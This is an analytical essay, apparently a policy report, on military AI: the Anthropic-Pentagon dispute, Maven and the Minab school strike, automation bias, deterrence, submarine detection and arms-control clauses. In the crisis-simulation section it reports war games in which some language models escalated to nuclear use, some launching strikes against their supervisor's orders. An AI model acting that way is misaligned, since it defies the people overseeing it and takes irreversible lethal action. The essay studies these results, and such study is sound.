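The argument became a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, a right that the January strategy requires in all contracts for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to control them. The company offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability.

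The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use the models for either purpose, and that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company sued. The June memorandum later told agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. It also told them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies.

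The Pentagon has a strong case on authority, because elected governments answer for how their armed forces fight, and a commander should not discover in mid-operation that a supplier has withdrawn a tool. That case has no bearing on whether the models are reliable enough. Anthropic knows its models better than any buyer does and was arguing against its own sales, which makes its warning more credible. But it is not an independent tester, and its judgement applied to the models of early 2026, not to single-task recognisers or later models.

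Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. A defence official therefore overstated the rule in June by telling NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". An official asked to approve a weapon controlled by a general-purpose model would probably be unable to answer the second of the six questions, because nobody could yet list the conditions under which the model's performance had been established.

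## Writing doctrine and plans around uncertain performance

After officials approve a system, planners must decide how many units to buy, what to send them against and who may order their use. They base these decisions on performance figures. For a learned system, these figures are ranges that hold only in tested conditions.

### What planners do with a performance figure

Suppose an army wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 trucks, and a drone has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the truck it is sent against. Two drones per truck give 84 per cent and three give 94, so planners allot three and buy 300. If tests show only that the drone's chance lies between 45 and 75 per cent, the army needs two to four drones per truck, or 200 to 400. A cautious planner would buy 400. But melting snow could push the drone's chance below 45 per cent by an amount no test has measured.

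Rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force, can also depend on a performance figure. Lavender is Israeli software that searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) say they think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. A rule that sets a minimum confidence level works only if the software's confidence scores are accurate. The US Air Force's missile-finding program was right about 25 per cent of the time when its scores implied 90, so a commander who required 90 per cent confidence could have acted on reports that were mostly wrong.

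Commanders commonly let junior officers approve strikes that pose little risk to civilians and keep the riskier ones for themselves. If software underestimates the risk to civilians, a strike that the senior officer should have reviewed may never reach them.

### Illustration 1: 100 drones and one shared flaw

Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, give or take 3 (the standard deviation, √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1)). The chance that at least 80 work is above 99.9 per cent.

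Now suppose that the only cause of failure is a flaw in the network all the drones carry, and that this flaw has a 10 per cent chance of disabling all of them on any given mission. The average is still 90 working drones, but on one mission in ten none work. A report that gave only the average would not show this common-mode failure.

Spare drones don't help, because a fleet of 1,000 would still have a 10 per cent chance of failing completely. Experience can also mislead, because after 20 missions there would be a 12 per cent chance that the army had never met the flaw and had recorded 2,000 successful flights. The 10 per cent figure assumes that the flaw appears at random, but an enemy who discovered it would wait to exploit it until the day of an important attack.

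### Illustration 2: 1,000 target nominations in a day

If a headquarters uses software that nominates 1,000 targets a day, and the software's precision could be anywhere from 85 to 98 per cent, each day's list contains between 20 and 150 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors would leave between 4 and 30. Ten teams sharing the work around the clock would each have about 14 minutes per target.

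The precision and the catch rate are invented, but the pace is not. The Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces reach about 1,000 targets in a day at the start of the Iran war. War on the Rocks reports that the programme has since claimed 5,000 in a day, and that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With the same ten teams, the figures become:

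| Nominations | Errors per day | Errors left if reviewers catch 80% | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 150 to 20 | 30 to 4 | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 750 to 100 | 150 to 20 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3,600 to 480 | 720 to 96 | 36 seconds |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because reviewers with 36 seconds per target are unlikely to catch 80 per cent of the errors. They might notice that a picture shows a bus, but they could not find out whether a building had changed hands.

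In 2024 tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. This is the nearest public figure available, but it measures object recognition, not the precision of a finished target list. War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has since closed.

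### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of this speed protected people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence on threats to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

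The target count measures the campaign's speed but not its success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted there, believes leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

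On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by about 2017, and the school had its own website.

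The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by 26 November, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account of the inquiry comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They said the military's targeting records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

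The officials also blamed staff cuts. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether reviewers would have raised questions about it.

The main dispute is over AI's share of the blame. According to the same officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir answers that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times cites former military officials who blame people, because people had compiled the outdated data. It also reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill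 Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting establishes that an AI system independently chose the school.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. Maven may have met its written requirements but been unsuitable for the way staff used it, which would be a failure of validation, not verification. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so such a check was feasible, although leaving it out may not have breached any requirement.

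A more accurate image recogniser would not necessarily have saved the school, because the error was in a database entry. If the software and the reviewers rely on the same outdated entry, they can fail together, like the drones in the first illustration. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Their non-binding report found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

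### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April, weeks after the strike, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the public account of it comes from Bloomberg journalists who reviewed it, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

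The doctrine also warns forces not to over-rely on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. It also suggests using AI to compare data from several sources, which might catch an outdated entry if one of the sources is independent of the database.

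A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the new chapter, which is about the future, because the official was describing current practice.

Moving people from initiating attacks to monitoring them would change what happens when reviewers fall behind. Suppose they fail to reach 100 of the 1,000 nominations in the second illustration. If a person has to start each attack, those 100 do not happen, but if a person only has to stop the wrong ones, all 100 go ahead, including 2 to 15 errors that nobody has looked at.

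### Can human review replace verification?

Human review can make up for unverified software only if reviewers notice its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's advice was random.

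When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it.

The team did not intend the task to model real targeting, where analysts can go back to the images and request more of them. Deferring to the robot was not foolish, since nobody had told the participants how accurate it was. But wartime reviewers are often in a similar position, because they may never learn which of their earlier decisions were right.

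Kahn and colleagues found more encouraging results among future officers. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. This suggests that military education helps, but the comparison cannot show that it caused the difference. The cadets had also volunteered for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, so the results may not hold for tired officers working through a list of 1,000 targets.

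Other research also suggests that expertise matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, nobody advised by a robot reported following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because people may not notice how much advice has swayed them.

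More accurate software can also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review, which found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the second illustration, suppose that precision is 98 per cent but reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 40 per cent of the errors. They would leave 12 errors, which is still fewer than the 30 left at 85 per cent precision, but planners who assumed a fixed catch rate would expect only 4.

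Distrust can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Human review stopped an operation based on an AI error at least once in 2026, but only after the operation had begun. In the spring, an American analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it produced the false finding that the cargo included parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely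 and called off the operation. The story comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. If the account is right, the standard format hid the chatbot's role, and knowing about it would have prompted officials to check the finding earlier.

An army could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known false targets in the list, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they caught 40 of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 67 to 89 per cent. The planted errors would have to include both outdated records and misread images, since reviewers may be good at catching one kind and poor at catching the other.

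### What crisis simulations show

A planning staff that asks a general-purpose model for advice in a crisis cannot check the advice against a known correct answer, so researchers have studied how models behave in simulated crises. Several more war games have followed the earlier ones in which five models escalated. Fujimoto and Benz cite one with 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not remove the danger and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

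In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one it played against the other models, but in games with a deadline it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser nuclear move and an accident escalated it.

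Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report a very different headline figure in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, although nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

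Part of the gap comes from counting whole games rather than single decisions. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the deadlines, the accidents, an opponent who retaliates and the choice of models.

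The benchmark's most useful result for a planning staff is how often the answers changed. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks only once could mistake a chance answer for settled advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

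Neither study predicts what a government would do. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. In a sample of escalation questions, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options, which the models did 19 per cent of the time. Newer models have since surpassed those tested in both studies.

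AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand the decision to launch over to AI. It also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in that decision, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. This is persuasive about launch authority but less so about advice, since the false report on the Chinese ship nearly caused a confrontation even though nobody had given a machine any authority.

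### Planning for a range

Planners can respond in four main ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is to give the system a narrower mission. If the software in the second illustration nominated only vehicles in open country by day, its precision might lie between 95 and 98 per cent, so 20 to 50 of every 1,000 nominations would be wrong, instead of 20 to 150. The enemy could respond by moving at night or into towns. Planners can also limit a mission by the age of its data. Requiring an analyst to check a building's record against recent images before anyone strikes it would probably have exposed the mistake at Minab, but it would have slowed the opening attack.

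Mixing suppliers protects against a flaw in one network. Suppose that the army in the first illustration gives 50 drones one network and 50 another, and that each network has its own independent 10 per cent chance of failing:

| Fleet of 100 drones | Average working | Chance at least 80 work | Chance at least 40 work | Chance none work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 90 | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Practically zero |
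| One network, shared flaw | 90 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Two networks, separate flaws | 90 | 81% | 99% | 1% |

The mixed fleet is much better if 40 drones are enough for the mission, but worse if 80 are needed, because the mission would then fail if either network did. The gain also shrinks if both suppliers trained on the same footage and their networks share its gaps. If the failure of one network gave the other a 50 per cent chance of failing too, the chance of losing every drone would be 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

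In May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate the models did not grow to match. And if eight models used the same outdated database entry, their assessments of the target would not be independent.

With staged delegation, software first makes suggestions, then acts once a person approves, and later acts under monitoring. Commanders move to the next stage when the evidence supports it and go back when conditions change. For example, they might ask for the 299 consecutive correct results that the earlier test required for 99 per cent reliability. At 1,000 nominations a day, the software could produce 299 in about seven hours, but checking whether they were correct would take far longer. The test also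 assumes that trials are independent, and nominations based on one database are not.

Staged delegation therefore depends on someone investigating each strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

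A fallback plan is the only one of the four that can help against a flaw nobody has imagined, provided the fallback does not share that flaw. An army that relies on 100 drones to stop a column of trucks could keep artillery within range, with observers who can find the trucks themselves. A headquarters needs trained people as its fallback, which is expensive. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the army keeps only the 20, it can't return to the old method when the software fails. It would have to give up part of the saving to keep enough analysts in practice to handle at least the most urgent targets by hand.

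## Judging a rival's learned systems and deterring with one's own

An army that does not know how its own drones will perform in melting snow knows even less about the enemy's. Stealing the enemy's test reports would help only a little, because those reports have gaps too. An intelligence analyst therefore has to estimate both what a rival's learned systems can do and what the rival's leaders believe those systems can do, since the leaders will act on their beliefs in a crisis even if they are wrong.

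### The available signs

| Sign | What it suggests | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How large a model the rival could train | What it trained, and for whom |
| Staff | Which problems the rival takes seriously | Whether the work succeeded |
| Published models and papers | A lower bound on what its engineers can do | What the armed forces have added in secret |
| Exercises | Which units and sensors can work together | Performance against an enemy trying to defeat them |
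| Combat use | What has worked at least once | Failures that nobody filmed, and other conditions |

Compute is among the easiest things to estimate, because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put the American and Chinese share of the world's supply at more than two-thirds. But they note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two, and that no clear line separates civilian AI from military AI. A count of a country's chips therefore mostly measures its industry. Even a perfect count would leave a wide range of possible capabilities, since better elicitation can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Training a drone's vehicle recogniser takes so little compute that it would not stand out.

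Analysts can download and test a rival's published model, which they cannot do with the other signs of its capability. The tests give only a lower bound, because the rival's army may have trained its own copy further on secret data.

It is easy to read too much into military exercises. Graham and Singer (2025), in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe joint drills near Vladivostok in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Chinese state media said the goal was to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide. The drills are good evidence that the two navies can link their networks, but not of how often they would find a submarine hiding from both.

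A rival can field a system that has not passed demanding tests. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating Directive 3000.09, told a US commission on China that Beijing tolerates more risk than the United States in deploying imperfect systems (Horowitz 2026). An analyst who assumed that China applied American standards would overrate the first systems it deployed at sea.

### The missile gap

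American intelligence made a famous error of this kind about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, spoke as if many more were ready. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history of the episode, says that analysts had little evidence beyond a few flight tests and rough guesses about factory capacity. Each service interpreted this evidence differently, and the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest estimate of the number of missiles.

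| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Earlier national estimate | 140 to 200 |
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |

The first row comes from the *National Intelligence Estimate* and the last two from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), both from the Office of the Historian. By the time the estimate fell, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and the gap was in its favour.

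Corona reconnaissance satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, did the most to settle the question. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that senior generals thought the first ICBM was a failure and Khrushchev's boasts were a bluff. By September 1961 analysts judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. They could set an upper bound of 25 by counting the sites they had found and allowing for a few more in the remaining areas.

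That method worked because the missiles were physical objects in a finite territory and the Soviet leadership knew how many it had. Photographs cannot show how often a recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and a spy with Penkovskiy's access could report only what the rival's own testers had found.

### Private information as a cause of war

Errors about strength matter most when they lead to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two governments fight when both know that settling their dispute would spare them the losses of war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each side at least $31.

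If both sides are too confident, no deal will satisfy them both. If each is certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and a split of $100 cannot give both that much. More generally, let *p* be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning and *r* the second state's estimate of its own. With these costs, no deal satisfies both once *p* + *r* reaches 1.4.

Governments could avoid this by comparing what they know, but they have reasons not to. Rivals discount everyone's claims because weak states gain by exaggerating their strength, and a strong state may lose its advantage by revealing it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to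 believe Japanese boasts, and that Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

In Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops meets this condition because it is expensive and risks war, but issuing a press release about a new AI system does not.

### When the owner does not know either

Fearon's theory concerns facts that one side knows and the other does not. The owner of a learned weapon may not know the facts either, and it is unclear whether this makes war less likely.

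One argument for caution is that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so a deal remains possible even when both are uncertain. In this model, however, uncertainty alone does not make war less attractive. If a state's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent, its overall chance is 50 per cent, the same as if it were sure of that figure.

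A better argument is that learned weapons could discourage war by making its outcomes more extreme, since common-mode failure can disable many systems at once. Fearon notes that technology which makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less so, can discourage war because governments care most about survival. Suppose a government values keeping all of a disputed territory at 100, half at 70 and none at 0, and fighting reduces that value by 20. A war that reliably ends in an even split is then worth 50, while one equally likely to end in complete victory or complete defeat is worth only 30 on average.

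The opposing argument is that governments with the same facts often disagree. Fearon calls it entirely plausible that military analysts may reach different conclusions because war is so complex, but he sets this aside as "bounded rationality", meaning limited ability to work through a hard problem. The missile gap is strong evidence for this argument. The services belonged to one government and shared much of the same intelligence, yet their estimates differed by a factor of four, in ways that favored their own budgets.

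Learned weapons leave more room for rivals to disagree about who would win. Imagine that tests put one state's chance of winning at anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent, depending on how well its drones work. Its leaders believe the higher figure, while the other side believes the lower one and so puts its own chance at 55 per cent. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 130 per cent. If they are fighting over $100 and war would cost each side $20, a deal is possible up to a total of 140 per cent. If uncrewed weapons cut that cost to $10, the limit falls to 120 per cent and no deal is possible. Opening the files would have corrected Russia's mistake in 1904, but here both sides could read the same test reports and still disagree.

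American analysts overestimated their rival, which led to an arms build-up and not to an attack. A careful planner will probably err the same way with learned systems, using low estimates of how well friendly weapons will perform and high estimates for enemy ones. When both sides are uncertain, governments are therefore more likely to buy weapons than to start wars. The exception is a leader who sees only films of successful tests and becomes too confident to make a deal that would avoid war.

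Two governments can also fight even when they agree about their present strength. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this is the greater danger as one country approaches superintelligence. The danger grows if a government cannot put a limit on what its rival's next model will do. But *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that conditions like these are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random.

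### Revealing or concealing

Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. A spy ring exposed the tracking, the Soviet navy responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. But a secret capability cannot deter anyone, and a rival is likely to disbelieve a claim made without evidence.

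Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how easily they could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. The United States allegedly hid CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviet Union could have cheaply repaired the weakness it exploited. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States disclosed its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio, since the method was not unique and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive. Deception sometimes lets a government reveal a capability without helping the rival counter it. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed it false details about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

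These tests are hard to apply to the drone's recogniser. Its owner could reveal it and retrain it later, but has reason to keep it secret if an enemy might defeat it with a bucket of paint. The owner cannot tell how serious that risk is without knowing which patterns of paint would work. Disclosure may also help others copy a capability, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. This risk is high for AI because other laboratories can learn where to look from the news that something is possible, as with the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

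### The withdrawn test reports

In 2026 the Pentagon became more secretive about its weapons tests. On 30 July Amy Henninger, who heads its independent weapons testing office, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, says the reports often described weapons' shortcomings. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said it restricted access because adversaries could use AI and other tools "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

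The worry is reasonable. A language model can compare 25 years of reports in an afternoon, and a list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails would be close to instructions for defeating it. But withdrawing old reports does little to prevent rivals from using them this way, because foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to download them and POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies in its own archive.

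The removal may also be unlawful. Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, told the Pentagon in a letter that the law requires an unclassified version whenever a test report is classified or controlled. Greg Williams of POGO cites a 2011 law that requires such reports to appear online. Officials also briefly took the reports down after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

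Secrecy also weakens deterrence. A government that publishes its weapons' failures is easier to believe when it reports a success, because a government with poor weapons would be reluctant to publish its failures. By Fearon's standard, the reports were a better signal than most announcements.

### Threatening with a learned weapon

Fujimoto and Benz write that to deter an attack, a state must show its adversary that the attack would probably fail or would do the attacker too much harm. A demonstration of a learned weapon does this poorly. If an army shows ten drones hitting ten trucks in independent trials, the zero-failure formula supports a success rate of at least 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only in the weather and terrain shown. Film of the trials would also show the enemy the height and angle from which the drone attacks, which helps in designing camouflage.

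The army could also have staged the film. If its drones hit half the time, it needs only about 20 attempts to record ten hits, and it can discard the footage of the misses. The Soviet Union could not edit its record of nuclear tests this way, because foreign seismometers recorded them.

Supporters of learned weapons can make a strong case that repeated combat use builds a record, since the enemy helps to choose the conditions and sees many of the failures. If outsiders could count 150 hits in 200 independent attacks, they could put the success rate between about 69 and 81 per cent. But they rarely see every attack, and attacks in one campaign share weather, terrain and tactics, so they are not fully independent. The record also becomes outdated when the enemy changes its camouflage or the owner retrains the network.

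Some threats can deter without much accuracy. The campaign against Iran showed that US forces could strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a government considering war with the United States will take that seriously even if it doubts the choice of targets. The campaign is much weaker evidence that US forces could destroy particular hidden missiles on the first attempt.

Fearon observes that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others think. The owner of a learned weapon has a similar incentive to use it in combat if tests and demonstrations cannot establish what it does.

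### Hunting missile submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on submarines that an enemy cannot find. A country that loses its bombers and land-based missiles in a surprise attack can still retaliate from the sea, so the attacker gains little by striking first. If AI made submarines easy to find, this protection would weaken.

In August 2025 engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system that combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of the water. They claimed that only one submarine in 20 would escape, according to Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (2025). DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) adds that the figure comes from computer simulations and raises the possibility of psychological warfare. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, published by the British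 defence institute RUSI, treats the study as support for a design and not "a declaration of existent capability". The simulation assumed several layers of linked sensors, and the system would presumably also need detailed data on how each target sounds.

Experts disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden in the longer term. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection. Sanchez calls this gain evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, concluded that the task of countering future detection "may be insuperable".

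Partly because of geography, sonar can be useful without exposing every submarine in the ocean. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres. If a sensor can hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, it covers about 314 square kilometres, so covering 30 million would take about 95,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range, it would take about 24,000, which is still an enormous network. Across a strait 200 kilometres wide, doubling the range would cut the number from ten to five. China's submarines have to pass through such straits to reach the open Pacific, so better sonar threatens them more than it threatens American submarines.

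History is a reason not to rely entirely on Sanchez's forecast. Long and Green found that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles achieved much more than most analysts believed, so forces that their owners thought safe were vulnerable. According to McHugh, a US Navy captain, a Pentagon task force in the late 1960s tried to determine how safe America's own 41 missile submarines were, but found that too little was known about both the threat and the physics to give a definite answer.

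A planner today faces the same difficulty, and a rival can also improve its software without moving any sensors. A rival's trials might show that it finds at least 30 per cent of ten submarines at sea. At 30 per cent, if each search succeeds or fails independently, its chance of finding all ten is about 0.0006 per cent, so it would be reckless to attack. The submarines' owner has no access to those trials and may fear that the rate is 95 per cent, as in the Chinese study. The chance of losing all ten would then be about 60 per cent.

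The rival's doubts about its own system therefore help to prevent an attack, but the submarines' owner cannot count on them. The submarines' chances of being detected also may not be independent, because submarines of one class sound alike. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival's software has learned to recognise that class anywhere its sensors reach, building more of the same submarines will not reduce that chance. The owner could vary the designs, keep the submarines far from straits and sensor networks, or plan to launch its land-based missiles as soon as radar reports an attack. Launching on warning needs no new submarines, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

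## Choosing what an arms-control agreement should limit

Two governments that fear for their missile submarines could agree to limit the software used to hunt submarines, but their negotiators would first have to decide what about the software to limit. The nuclear treaties limited yields, missiles and warheads, which outsiders can measure or count. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an agreement is feasible only if states are clear about what it covers, can comply with it and can check that others do. An agreement also has a better chance if it needs fewer states.

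### Five sample clauses

| What the treaty limits | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Capability | No party shall possess an AI system able to succeed in more than half of its attempts at an agreed set of simulated attacks on computer networks. |
| Training compute | No party shall train a model with more than 10^26 operations. |
| Platform | No party shall deploy more than 10,000 armed uncrewed aircraft. |
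| Use | No party shall use an autonomous weapon against anything except objects that are military by nature. |
| Process | Each party shall test every autonomous weapon in realistic conditions before fielding it, and again after every material change. |

For each clause, a drafter has to ask what counts as a breach, what evidence would show one, and whether a party could get around the wording with a software update.

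### A ceiling on capability

The capability clause addresses the danger most directly. A party breaches it by owning a system that can succeed in more than half of its attempts, even if nobody has used it for an attack. Inspectors could prove a breach fairly easily. If a model succeeded in 65 of 100 independent attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 55 to 74 per cent, which is entirely above half.

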